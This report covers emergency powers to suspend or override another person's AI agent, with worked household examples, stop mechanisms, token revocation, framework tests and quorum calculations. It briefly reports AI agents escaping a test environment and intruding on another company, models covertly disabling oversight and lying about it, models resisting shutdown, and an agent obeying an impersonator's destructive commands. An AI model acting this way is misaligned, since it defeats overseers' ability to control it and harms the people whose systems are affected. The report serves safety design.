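# Emergency powers to suspend or override another person's AI agent, and how they are misused

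## What it means to suspend someone else's agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks through tools, accounts or devices, with little supervision. For example, an agent with access to a user's email account can send the messages it drafts, rather than leaving that to the user as a chatbot would. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and usually also starts it, corrects it and switches it off. An emergency power lets someone else stop the agent when there is no time to ask the principal or establish whether anything is wrong.

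Definitions of an agent differ slightly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, uses the term for systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, has more exact criteria. It includes only products that work without continuous input from the user, make at least three tool calls on their own towards a broadly stated goal, change things outside the conversation, and adapt to new kinds of task.

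Inside such a system, the language model only produces requests ("transfer $4,000 to this account"). A separate program holds the passwords and digital keys and carries out the requests. Perez points out that this program is conventional software, so revoking a key or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model produces. An outsider's chance of stopping an agent depends largely on this.

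### One night, five onlookers

Suppose an agent pays a household's bills, answers its principal's messages and controls the heating and door locks. The principal goes to bed at eleven with the phone on silent. At 2:50 a.m. the agent sends $4,000 to an account it has never paid before. Ten minutes later it sends another $4,000, and then a third payment of the same amount. Someone who sees only the payments can't tell whether they are legitimate. The principal may have told the agent that evening to pay the deposit on a flat in instalments, or the agent may be paying a false invoice that arrived during the night.

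Somebody who notices could watch by reading the alerts or the agent's log, but that changes nothing, and the fourth payment goes out on schedule. A suspension stops the agent temporarily and keeps its memory, permissions and task list intact so that it can resume. A suspension can also be partial, putting the agent in a reduced mode where the payments stop but listed essential functions, here the heating and the locks, keep running. Termination ends the agent permanently, so it cannot be resumed.

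An override goes further than a suspension because the holder (the person or body, other than the principal, who has the power) replaces the agent's decision or the principal's instruction with their own, for example by sending money to a different account or unlocking the front door. A holder needs only a reason to think that carrying on is dangerous to suspend an agent, but to override it they also need a view of what should happen instead and the right to impose it. The two are less distinct in practice, since a holder who suspends an agent an hour before the rent is due has more or less decided that the rent will be late.

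In this example, the principal's partner is away on a night shift, because a partner at home could wake the principal and nobody would need an emergency power. Five parties might want to stop the agent, and each has a different view of it.

| Who | What they can see at three in the morning | What they can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner | Alerts from the joint account; what the couple have said to each other about money | Perhaps the joint account; the agent only with the principal's password |
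| Bank | Amount, time, destination and the account's history | Payments from that account |
| Payee | Money arriving, and whether the principal owed it | Nothing, though it can send the money back |
| Platform (the company that runs the agent) | The agent's instructions, its messages and the steps it has taken | The whole agent, heating and locks included |
| Police | Nothing until somebody calls | Nothing directly; an officer has to go to the bank or the platform |

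The partner probably knows whether there is a flat, which settles the matter, but has the least power to act. The platform could do the most, but it doesn't know about the flat. A payee who sent the false invoice knows what is going on and will keep quiet. The bank sees an odd payment much like any other, and may not even know that a machine is making it. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in the index do not disclose to third parties by default that they are AI. They worked from public documents and did not test the products, so the finding covers only what developers had documented up to the end of 2025.

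Perez treats this dispersal as the central legal difficulty with agents. The party with authority to halt the system may lack the means, and the party best placed to recognise the danger may have neither authority nor means. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing for policymakers, calls whoever can technically operate a given switch its "intervention owner", and notes that this party need not be the developer or owner of the technology.

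Outsiders can sometimes stop a harm without understanding it. In July 2026, several hundred agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The bank in the example can likewise refuse the fourth transfer based on the transfer alone. But a refusal blocks only that action and leaves the agent running, still in control of the principal's messages and door locks and possibly able to pay from a second account.

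### Acting first and reviewing later

Ordinarily, a person who wants to interfere with someone else's affairs asks that person or a court for permission first. Under an emergency power, the holder stops the agent first, and a later review examines whether the suspension was justified and whether it should continue.

The main argument for this order is that some losses happen before anyone can answer a question. In one scenario in Perez, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its principal can read the confirmations. Reversing the completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete. The household payments raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If the bank must wait for consent until the principal wakes at seven, the money may have left the receiving account hours earlier.

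Another problem with asking the principal is that the agent answers the principal's messages. A bank that writes "Did you authorise this?" may get a quick, fluent yes from the agent in question. The agent need not be lying, because an agent working from a false invoice would confirm the payment. But it could lie. Perez cites experiments in which models covertly disabled their oversight mechanisms and denied it when questioned, though the set-ups were stylised and nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use.

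Acting first can be justified even when fraud is unlikely. Suppose waiting until morning would permanently lose $12,000 if the invoice is false, while a needless pause would cost $300 in late fees if it is genuine. Pausing then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 300 in 12,300, or about one in forty. The threshold is this low only because a mistaken pause does little harm. It would be higher if the pause also shut down the heating in January or left the principal's elderly father outside a locked door. The calculation also assumes that whoever holds the power is honestly trying to estimate the chance of fraud.

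Courts have accepted the argument from urgency in other settings. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a statute that lets the government order an immediate halt to a surface mine without a prior hearing. According to the summary in U.S. Reports, the lack of a hearing is justified where "swift action is necessary to protect the public health and safety". The summary also refers to the statute's objective criteria for such orders, which mean that officials don't act on a hunch alone. The case concerned a public authority and a regulated business, so it does not authorize a bank, let alone a partner, to act the same way. By contrast, Perez notes that under the federal workplace safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to petition a court.

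Requiring permission before a suspension delays it, and what is lost during the delay may be impossible to recover. Acting first puts the principal at a disadvantage, because the holder's judgment stands until the review, whether or not it is right. If nobody carries out the review, a temporary suspension effectively becomes a termination.

### A stop nobody uses, and a stop used wrongly

Two accidents on one escalator near Boston show how much can go wrong with even a simple stop mechanism. Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026. The moving steps caught his clothing and tightened his shirt around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about twelve people walked past before one called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after the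 fall. Perez reports that two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked red button beside them until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

Giving people the power to stop something evidently does not ensure that they will use it. Riders who were willing to help did not reach for the button, even though the hazard was in plain view, the button was marked as the law requires, and they needed no one's permission to press it.

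The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, then launched a campaign reminding riders that they can stop an escalator. On July 31 the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and this time, Perez writes, someone used the stop within about two minutes. She came away with a hand injury. The campaign may well have helped, but two accidents are too few to show it. The person who pressed the button was also riding just ahead of the woman, according to the Boston television station WHDH (2026), and so was placed differently from a commuter who comes upon a man already on the ground. Riders had found the button before the campaign, too. CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned* reports that a passenger hit the emergency stop in 2021 when an escalator at the MBTA's Back Bay station ran backwards, an accident after which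 ambulances took away nine people.

The opposite failure is a stop without good cause. An escalator's emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw riders off balance, unlike the gentler "glide stop" that operators use for routine halts. In a 1997 Maryland case reproduced on vLex, Eugene Holzhauer had injured a shoulder when a department-store escalator stopped suddenly. The court declined to presume that the store had been negligent. Perez cites the case to illustrate the wider problem that when everyone present can press the button, it may be impossible to establish afterwards who is responsible.

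Measures to prevent misuse of an emergency stop tend to hinder its proper use, while measures to make it easier to use tend to invite misuse. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. The penalties for needless use in London's railway byelaws are one attempt to deter misuse without hindering proper use.

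Agents are open to both failures, in less visible forms. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. Unlike at Davis, where nobody pressed the button, there is no button here for someone who might want to press it. The opposite failure, in which an agent obeys a stop order from someone with no right to give one, has happened. A stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions, and it shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

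It is hard to say how common each failure is. Perez had two language models independently code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and no stop occurred in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained. That figure probably overstates how often stops go unused, because a system stopped in time is less likely to appear in a database of harms. The database is also a poor guide to wrongful stops. If a man suspends his wife's agent during a quarrel so that she cannot pay for a taxi, the stop is unlikely to be recorded there as an AI incident, although it may be part of coercive control, a pattern of domination through fear, isolation, surveillance or restriction.

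### The working parts of the power

Perez asks four questions about any stop: what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. For a temporary stop of a household's agent, it is easier to take these in a slightly different order and discuss the aftermath separately.

The power to suspend an agent is defined first by its effect: what halts, what keeps running, and whether the result is a safe state, in which neither the agent nor anything it was operating does further harm. For the sleeping principal, a safe state might mean that outgoing payments wait, the heating holds its last setting, and the doors still open from the inside. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that whoever orders a stop look for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, and work out beforehand how to verify that it has worked. The stop site,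 the point in the system where the halt is applied, is an engineering choice with several options.

Standing is the recognised right to order a suspension, or to have one's evidence count. These two rights are worth keeping apart. The partner who knows that there is no flat could report this to the bank, and the bank could be required to take the report seriously, without the partner having the power to suspend the principal's agent.

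The trigger is the evidence or event that justifies the stop. Three large payments to a new account in the middle of the night may be enough to justify holding a fourth, but they are a much weaker reason for cutting off the principal's messages.

Once the agent has stopped, a reviewer has to tell the principal what happened and why, hear about the flat if there is one, and decide whether the suspension should continue. The reviewer should preferably not be the person who ordered the suspension.

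A kill switch does not provide for returning an agent to service. Before the agent restarts, someone has to review the tasks it had already scheduled and the instructions it had already sent. If the platform switches the agent back on at seven with the false invoice still in the inbox, the agent may make the fourth payment before the principal has finished reading the bank's message.

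## How a suspension takes effect in a running agent

Suppose that at 3:15 a.m., five minutes before the fourth payment, the company running the household's agent decides to suspend it. One command will not be enough, because the agent consists of a language model on one company's servers, a program on another's, digital keys that the bank accepts, perhaps some helper agents, and requests already on their way to other services. Each part stops separately, and some can keep working for an hour after the others stop.

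### From the command to a confirmed halt

The command goes to the harness, the program that carries out the model's requests. The harness must check that the sender is entitled to give the command, then stop asking the model for new output. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, adds that it should start no new tools, withdraw any open approval requests, and stop the helper agents. Approval requests are easy to forget, but if "Approve payment of $4,000?" is still on the principal's phone, the principal could tap it by mistake and send the money from an agent everyone believes is off.

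Joshi tested these rules on Crewroom, a harness Joshi had developed. Crewroom passed a test of the central rule, that no tool or model request begins after a stop, but failed the stop item overall because another part of it did not hold. Even a developer who had written down exactly what a stop should do did not fully implement it. Crewroom met 11 of the checklist's 30 items, failed 14 and was not tested on 5. Joshi graded only this one program, with no second rater, so the score does not show how other harnesses would perform.

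Halting the model's output leaves the agent's keys valid, so the next step is to revoke them. An employer usually revokes a person's access once, when the person leaves, but an agent's access may need to be revoked far more often. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the end of a task, the removal of a tool, a change of model, a leaked key and signs of tampering among the occasions. There may also be several keys to revoke, because an agent that hands part of a job to a helper may give the helper a key derived from its own. In the architecture that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes, revoking the original key invalidates every key derived from it, directly or indirectly. Ordinary revocation is weaker because derived keys may survive it, a service may have stored an earlier permission, and the service may never check the key again for work it has already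 accepted (Zhu and Wang, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, 2026).

Meanwhile, some tools are in the middle of a job, and the harness has to cancel them. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested how well this works in six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Khan replaced the model with small fixed programs, so any failure came from the framework, and logged when each tool took effect. Stop controls imply that nothing further happens after a stop, and none of the six frameworks fully delivered that. Some tools took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout. In the household, the platform's screen could show "Cancelled" a few seconds before the payment goes out.

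All five frameworks that can pause an agent to wait for a person's approval had a similar flaw. If the agent starts two actions at once and only one needs approval, the framework holds that one but lets the other go ahead. This happened in 215 of Khan's 1,200 runs with live models. It may be rarer in everyday use, since the models made their changes one at a time in more natural episodes from a customer-service benchmark, and the flaw never appeared there.

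Somebody then has to find the helper agents, or sub-agents, which may be running on other companies' systems. This is much easier if the platform has kept a register. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends recording each agent's owner, operator, permitted tools and right to create sub-agents before it starts work. Stopping every helper on the list can be a mistake because a helper may serve more than one person. If the principal and the partner share a shopping helper, shutting it down would cancel the partner's groceries, but leaving it alone might let the principal's suspended purchases go through on the partner's authority. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, the helper continues only the work that the partner's authority alone covers, and the system records the change.

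To suspend the agent rather than just stop it, the platform must also save its memory, its task list and a log of its actions. Under Joshi's rule, the harness logs an action with outside effects before running it. If it logged the action afterwards, a stop in between would leave a completed payment out of the log. The saved state must also mark which steps are complete. Khan found that LangGraph, in both its Python and JavaScript versions, repeats work when a paused run resumes, so an action taken just before the pause happens twice. An agent that behaved this way, if suspended just after the third payment, might make that payment again when it resumed. Three other frameworks kept the completed work.

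The last step is to confirm the halt. Zhu and Wang describe a controller that has received a cancellation message, revoked the key and detected that the agent's process has exited. All three signs are accurate, but a queue on another company's server has already accepted a message from the agent, and a worker process there can still turn a reservation into a purchase. In their tests, which simulated the outside services, such a scheduled action went through in the two runs that only cancelled the task and in the one that only withdrew the authority at its source. It failed in all four runs where the receiving service also blocked the old authority, including one after a restart. In the household's case, the platform therefore also needs the bank to refuse the agent's requests.

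Zhu and Wang allow three answers to whether the agent has stopped: yes, no and indeterminate. If a service provides no way to check, the answer stays indeterminate however long the controller waits. People who raise the alarm also need to be told whether it worked. Perez describes a 2013 incident at Holland Park station on the London Underground, when smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

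### Six places to stop an agent

Perez lists six stop sites in a running agent. Different parties control them, and halting any one of them leaves something running.

| Stop site | Who usually controls it | What remains if only this site halts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's production of new output | Model provider | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| The connections to tools and services | Deployer (the organisation that puts the agent into use) | The program, which may retry, use another tool or take another route |
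| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The model, and the program too if someone starts it again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program, with tool calls already under way |
| The processors beneath the model | Chip maker or regulator | Processors already in use, since export controls govern only their purchase |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Anything running elsewhere; the cut may also corrupt the logs |

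Perez does not treat the list as complete. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 communicated through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. Cutting off that store would have been another way to interfere with them as a group, and it doesn't fall under any of the six headings.

A halt at any site in the table can disrupt a little or a lot, depending on how broad it is. Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish narrow interventions from broad ones at every level of the technology. A network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building, and a model provider can refuse requests from one household or withdraw the model from every customer. Broader interventions generally do more collateral damage, but a narrow one requires knowing where the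 trouble comes from. A platform that cannot tell which of a customer's four agents is making the payments may have to stop all four. If an agent has escaped its test environment without its developer's knowledge, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping it may take several broad measures in combination.

Companies already sell kill switches for agents, which differ in where they act and how much they stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's product cuts an agent off from its models at a gateway. Controls over devices, cloud systems, identities,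 apps and browsers were still in development at the launch in November, and CrowdStrike lists stopping agents by type as "coming soon". An agent without its model can't work out another payment, but an instruction that has already reached the bank still goes ahead. Both products are for organisations stopping agents on their own systems, and neither gives a partner or bank a way to stop a household's agent.

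Models have sometimes resisted being stopped in tests, so a stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation. TechTarget advises companies to build the switch as a separate control system, outside the agent's reasoning and prompts. To fix the frameworks' failures, Khan built SoundGate, a similar control that every action with outside effects has to pass through. It blocked every violation Khan had measured in all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change in the benchmark. That result assumes the agent has no way around the gate, which is hard to ensure when the agent has a web browser and a dozen accounts.

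A separate switch needs its own protection, because anyone who takes over a switch that can halt a whole company account can halt the company's agents at any time. Perez recalls that in 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely.

### How long a revoked key keeps working

Many agents prove their authority with an access token, a digital pass with an expiry time. A service can query the issuer each time to confirm that the token is still valid, or it can check the token offline by verifying the issuer's signature and reading the expiry time. An offline check is quick and works even when the issuer is unreachable, but it doesn't detect revocation, so the service accepts a revoked token until it expires.

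The longest possible delay is therefore the token's whole lifetime. If the issuer revokes a token immediately after issuing it, a 60-minute token stays usable for 60 minutes and a 5-minute token for 5 minutes. If the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, the average delay is half the lifetime, which is 30 minutes for the 60-minute token and 2.5 minutes for the 5-minute token.

In the example, suppose the payments come from a helper that the platform has not yet found. The platform revokes the helper's token at 3:15, but the helper received that token at 3:05 and it stays valid for an hour, until 4:05. At one payment every ten minutes, the helper can still pay at 3:20, 3:30, 3:40, 3:50 and 4:00, for another $20,000. If the helper had received a 5-minute token at 3:13, it would expire at 3:18, before the next payment. Either way, the issuer must also refuse to renew the token,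 or the helper will get another.

Shorter token lifetimes make an agent more dependent on the issuer's server. A 5-minute token needs twelve renewals an hour, and if the server fails, the agent loses its authority within five minutes even though nobody has ordered a stop. That may be a good thing for payments. As a related precaution, TechTarget recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with the system that controls it. In a home, however, anyone could then suspend an agent running on a computer there by unplugging the router.

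*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* favours pairing a lasting record of the agent's identity with brief, narrow authority. The household's agent could then hold a 5-minute token for payments and a longer one for the heating. The bank could also check with the issuer before every large transfer, which would remove the delay where it matters most.

Tokens account for only part of the time it takes to stop an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports a claim by the chip maker NVIDIA that one of its hardware designs can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of its trying to leave its boundary. That may be true on the agent's own machine, but the quarantine doesn't stop a helper running elsewhere with a valid token. People take longer to respond. Under the procedure that Axios describes at OpenAI, staff who receive an alert about an agent pause its activity unless they identify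 a false alarm within 30 minutes. The household's agent sent its first three payments in 20 minutes, less time than this procedure allows for review.

### Immediate stops, controlled stops and reduced mode

Engineers had to decide how abruptly to stop a machine long before AI agents existed. The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on.

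The agent equivalent of category 0 is what TechTarget calls a hard stop, which cuts the agent's connections, shuts down its program and revokes its keys all at once. This is the quickest option, but it can interrupt the agent partway through a task. The household's agent, for example, may have moved the rent out of savings but not yet sent it to the landlord. A controlled stop gives the harness time to finish or reverse the current step and clear the schedule before the keys are revoked. Harm can continue during those extra seconds, so the harness should run the closing sequence from a fixed list and not ask the model what to do next. Category 2 is closest to an ordinary suspension.

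Some processes are dangerous to stop abruptly. Perez explains that a chemical plant keeps heat and pressure under control while it runs, and that cutting the power can cause the release the operators wanted to prevent. On a modern train, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if someone pulls it at a platform. If someone pulls it between stations, the train keeps moving, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to a platform where people can get out.

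In reduced mode, the agent stops making payments but keeps running the heating and locks. This is possible only if each has a separate access key, because with a single key the platform can only stop everything or nothing. Separate keys may not be enough, since whatever misled the agent about the payments could also have misled it about the front door. A more cautious design takes the heating and locks away from the model during the suspension and runs them on a simple timetable that the principal has set beforehand.

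The 2013 derailment at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, shows that a well-meant stop can go badly wrong. Perez recounts that on the evening of July 5, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about seven miles above the town. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. Later that night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. With no engine running, the air leaked out, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the middle of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

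The firefighters had good reason to shut the engine down and did so correctly. The shutdown was dangerous because the engine was also keeping the air brakes pressurized, which a person looking at the fire could not see. Enough hand brakes would have held the train whether or not the engine was running. Canadian regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains, including a ban on leaving a locomotive unattended on main track when it is coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

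A household agent can have hidden jobs of this kind. Suppose it turns the heating down to 12°C at eleven every night and back up at five. If the agent is suspended overnight and the thermostat holds its last setting, the principal's elderly father wakes on a January morning in a 12°C house. A fixed moderate temperature is a safer fallback than the last setting. Somebody has to work this out for each device before an emergency, by asking what depends on the agent's next action. Perez notes that the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state" but never defines one. For an agent, what counts as a safe state depends on which of the six sites has stopped and on what the holder preserved in the process.

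### Why suspension and override need separate permissions

Suspending an agent takes away its abilities, while overriding it means using them. The holder suspends the household's agent by ordering the platform to block its keys, which the holder never sees. To override the agent, the holder needs either the keys or an agent that will accept the holder's instructions. If one permission covers both powers, anyone the principal trusts to stop a runaway payment can also send the money somewhere else.

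Separate permissions limit the damage when an unauthorized person gains access. If the stranger who copied an owner's display name had seemed authorized only to suspend the agent, the agent would have kept its files and privileges, and the owner could have restarted it, losing only some working time.

Some actions that look like part of a suspension are overrides, because they replace a decision of the agent or the principal with the holder's. Examples include deleting the agent's task list, cancelling an order it has placed, and restoring a file to yesterday's version. Choosing on the spot which functions stay on is also an override, as when a holder switches off everything except the door locks and location sharing. The principal can prevent this by setting the list of essential functions in advance. Reading the agent's messages should require a separate permission, since a holder can stop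 a payment without knowing what the principal wrote to a friend.

### What no stop undoes

A stop at 3:15 comes too late for the first three payments. Perez calls this the blind spot of stopping, because a halt at any of the six sites leaves in place whatever the agent has already done elsewhere:

- messages it has sent
- orders and payments it has placed
- entries it has made in calendars and databases
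- records it has changed

Anything the agent has started but not finished may also continue. Some of this can be reversed, but only through a further action. The principal can delete a calendar entry, and a shop may accept a cancellation. TechTarget describes rollback tools that return files and databases to an earlier state. Other effects can't be undone, such as a landlord having read a message. Recovering a settled payment usually depends on the recipient's goodwill, and someone who sent a false invoice is unlikely to return the money.

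Perez proposes that the law require a delay between certain instructions and their irreversible effects. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, a storage service would keep deleted files recoverable for a time, and a messaging service would wait before sending a message. Suppose the bank holds any large first payment to a new account for five hours. The $4,000 that the agent sent at 2:50 would settle at 7:50. The principal, who wakes at seven, could cancel all three payments and recover the $12,000, even if nobody had noticed the problem during the night.

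With such a delay, fewer situations are emergencies. The bank could leave the agent running and wait for the principal, and the partner would have less reason to have any power over the agent. But a suspension should also stop the five-hour countdown. Otherwise, if nobody looks at the queue while the agent is off, the payments will settle on time even though the agent has done nothing since 3:15.

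Delay can also do harm. A genuine deposit would arrive five hours late, perhaps after the landlord had let the flat to somebody else, and a call for an ambulance must not wait at all. Perez would limit the rule to actions harmful enough to justify the wait, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. Perez also proposes keeping copies of essential records, such as a person's medical and financial papers, where the agent cannot reach them. The owner can then restore any originals the agent altered or deleted before someone stopped it.

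## Who may order a suspension, and how the order is checked

Someone has to be entitled to stop the household's payments at 3:15 a.m., but none of the five onlookers has both the knowledge and the means. Whoever writes the rule has to choose who is entitled in advance, without knowing who will be awake or what they will be able to see. Five ways of giving people standing to order a suspension are common, and each has a different weakness.

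| Who has standing | How fast | Whom it leaves out | Who could exploit it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone present | Seconds, once somebody notices | People who see the harm from elsewhere | Any visitor; online, any stranger who can reach the agent |
| Contacts named in advance | Minutes, if one of them is awake | Bystanders, and principals with nobody they trust | A contact, or anyone holding a contact's phone |
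| Several people acting together | Slower, since a second person must answer | The same people, and a lone contact who is right | A group whose members influence one another |
| Counterparty or platform | Seconds, with automatic checks | People with private knowledge, such as the partner | A firm in a dispute with the principal |
| Trained responders | Minutes after somebody calls | Anyone whose problem nobody reports | Impostors, and officers who exceed their role |

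### Anyone present

Anyone close enough to press an escalator's stop button may stop it. This is the fastest arrangement because nobody has to look up a name or check a password. Perez argues that it works because anyone can see the hazard, ordinary knowledge is enough to recognise it, and stopping is generally safe. A household agent rarely meets those conditions. A visitor who notices the house getting cold can't tell a fault from the agent's night-time setting. It is also unclear who counts as present when an agent reads email, since anyone with the address can reach it from anywhere.

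The rule suits devices better than agents. A physical switch on the oven would let the child in Perez's kitchen stop the overheating without needing an account. Someone who pressed it as a prank might spoil dinner but would not affect the household's other affairs.

Railways give everyone on board a more limited power. A British law of 1868, Perez recounts, required trains to have a way for passengers to communicate with the crew, not a way to stop the train. By 1933 the alarm handle carried the words "to stop train pull handle". Current designs combine the two. Under the European Union's technical rules for trains, in the version on EUR-Lex (2025), the effect of the alarm depends on where the train is:

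- At a platform, or while the train is leaving one, the brakes come on at once. The driver can cancel the braking only after the train has come to a complete stop.
- Anywhere else, a light and a sound alert the driver. If the driver doesn't acknowledge the alarm within about ten seconds, the train brakes automatically, though the driver can still override the braking.

Between stations, the alarm alerts the driver, and the train brakes automatically only if nobody answers. BSI's *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system*, a standard for these alarms, says the purpose is to let the driver keep going or stop "at a safe location". The passenger can make the driver decide whether to stop, but the decision remains the driver's. Under the EU rules, if the alarm system has failed or staff have switched it off, using the alarm brakes the train directly, without the ten-second wait.

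A household agent could work the same way. Suppose the principal's elderly father has a button that alerts the platform's duty staff. If an employee acknowledges the alert within two minutes, that employee decides what to do. Otherwise, the agent's payments pause. A person or a separate program has to acknowledge the alert, because an agent that could do so itself could prevent the pause.

The EU rules also require that the driver's acknowledgement be perceptible where the passenger raised the alarm. Passengers at Holland Park in 2013 got no such reply. The *Rail Accident Report* (2014) by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) records that the driver took four minutes to open the doors. The same problem recurred in 2023, when smoke and a smell of burning entered a London Underground train leaving Clapham Common. An alarm stopped the train with two cars in the tunnel and four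 at the platform, and the doors stayed closed. About 100 of the estimated 500 passengers got themselves out, according to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024). RAIB found that passengers grew more alarmed because they received no suitable information and saw no effective action from staff. A father who presses his button and hears nothing may well unplug the router, which disconnects the heating as well as the payments.

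California's refinery rules also separate noticing a danger from deciding what to do about it. Perez explains that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A recommendation is weaker than a passenger alarm, because nothing shuts down automatically if the operator doesn't respond.

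### Contacts named in advance

The principal could instead register a few people with the platform, perhaps the partner, a sister and a friend, any of whom could have the payments held. They are more likely than the bank to know about the flat, and the principal has chosen them. But the hold may have to wait until one of them wakes up, and the partner, if on a night shift, may have left the phone in a locker.

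A list of named contacts excludes anyone the principal did not think of, such as a neighbour who hears the smoke alarm, and does not help a principal who has no one to name. The list also goes out of date. If a couple separates and neither remembers the setting, the former partner can still stop the agent months later. Asking the principal to confirm the list every few months would catch some of these cases.

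The people best placed to help are also the most likely to have their own motives. A sister may want to delay a payment on a flat because she thinks taking it is a bad idea. The principal can limit the damage by giving each contact authority over only one function, so that the sister can hold large payments but can't stop the agent from sending messages.

### Requiring several people to agree

A quorum is a rule that a suspension takes effect only when a set number of people agree to it. It makes misuse harder, but it also makes the power less available in a real emergency. To estimate both effects with invented numbers, suppose the principal has three contacts who act independently. Each is reachable in time with probability 0.6, and each has a 0.02 probability of misusing the power over a period such as a year.

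If any one of the three contacts can order the suspension, the power is unavailable only when all three are unreachable. The probability of that is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the power is available 93.6% of the time. The probability that at least one contact misuses it is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%.

If two of the three contacts must agree, availability is the chance that exactly two are reachable (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432) plus the chance that all three are (0.6³ = 0.216), or 64.8%. The probability of misuse, calculated the same way, is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%.

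| Contacts who must agree (invented numbers) | Available in an emergency | Misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of three | 93.6% | 5.9% |
| Any two of three | 64.8% | 0.12% |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.0008% |

On these figures, requiring two contacts makes misuse about fifty times rarer, but the power then fails in roughly one emergency in three, up from one in sixteen. That may be worthwhile if a wrongful suspension would do serious harm, but may not be if the agent is sending money out every ten minutes.

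The calculation does not hold when the contacts are relatives who influence one another. Suppose they are the principal's mother, brother and sister, and that any of them who wants to misuse the power asks the other two to help, each of whom agrees half the time. The chance that exactly one relative initially wants to misuse it is 3 × 0.02 × 0.98², or 5.8%. That relative finds at least one ally 75% of the time, which gives 4.3%. Adding the 0.12% chance that two or more independently want to misuse it brings the total to 4.4%.

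That is about 37 times the figure for independent contacts. The one-contact rule would give 5.9%, so requiring a second relative prevents only about a quarter of the misuse, and the power still fails in one emergency in three. Allies may also act in good faith. If the brother tells the mother that the agent "has gone wrong", she may believe him and agree, but her vote adds no evidence.

Relatives are also likely to be unreachable at the same time, for example at a wedding with their phones off. In the extreme case, all three are always reachable or unreachable together, and availability is 60% whether the rule requires one, two or three of them.

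A quorum works best when its members don't depend on each other and get their information from different places. A sister and a colleague would be better than a sister and a brother, and a sister plus an automatic alert from the bank might be better still. The principal could also let one contact hold payments for an hour and require a second to extend the hold. If the contacts are independent, the short hold would be available 93.6% of the time, and an abuser acting alone could delay payments by only an hour.

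Some quorums exist by accident. Perez points out that the permissions needed for a lasting halt may be split among different parties, who can then stop the agent only by acting together. Unlike a deliberate quorum, this arrangement doesn't guarantee that any party knows how to reach the others in the middle of the night.

### Counterparties and platforms

A bank or platform has systems running all night and can act on an automatic alert. Trading venues such as stock exchanges already have a power of this kind over other firms' automated trading. Under the EU's rules for trading venues, also on EUR-Lex, a venue must be able to suspend a member firm's access on its own initiative or at the request of any of the following:

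- the member itself
- a clearing member, meaning a firm that takes responsibility for settling trades
- the central counterparty, which stands between buyers and sellers, if its own rules provide for this
- the financial regulator

Apart from the member itself, the only private firms on this list are those that might have to cover losses if the member failed. A firm that only bought something from the member is not included, although it might be the first to notice that the member's prices made no sense.

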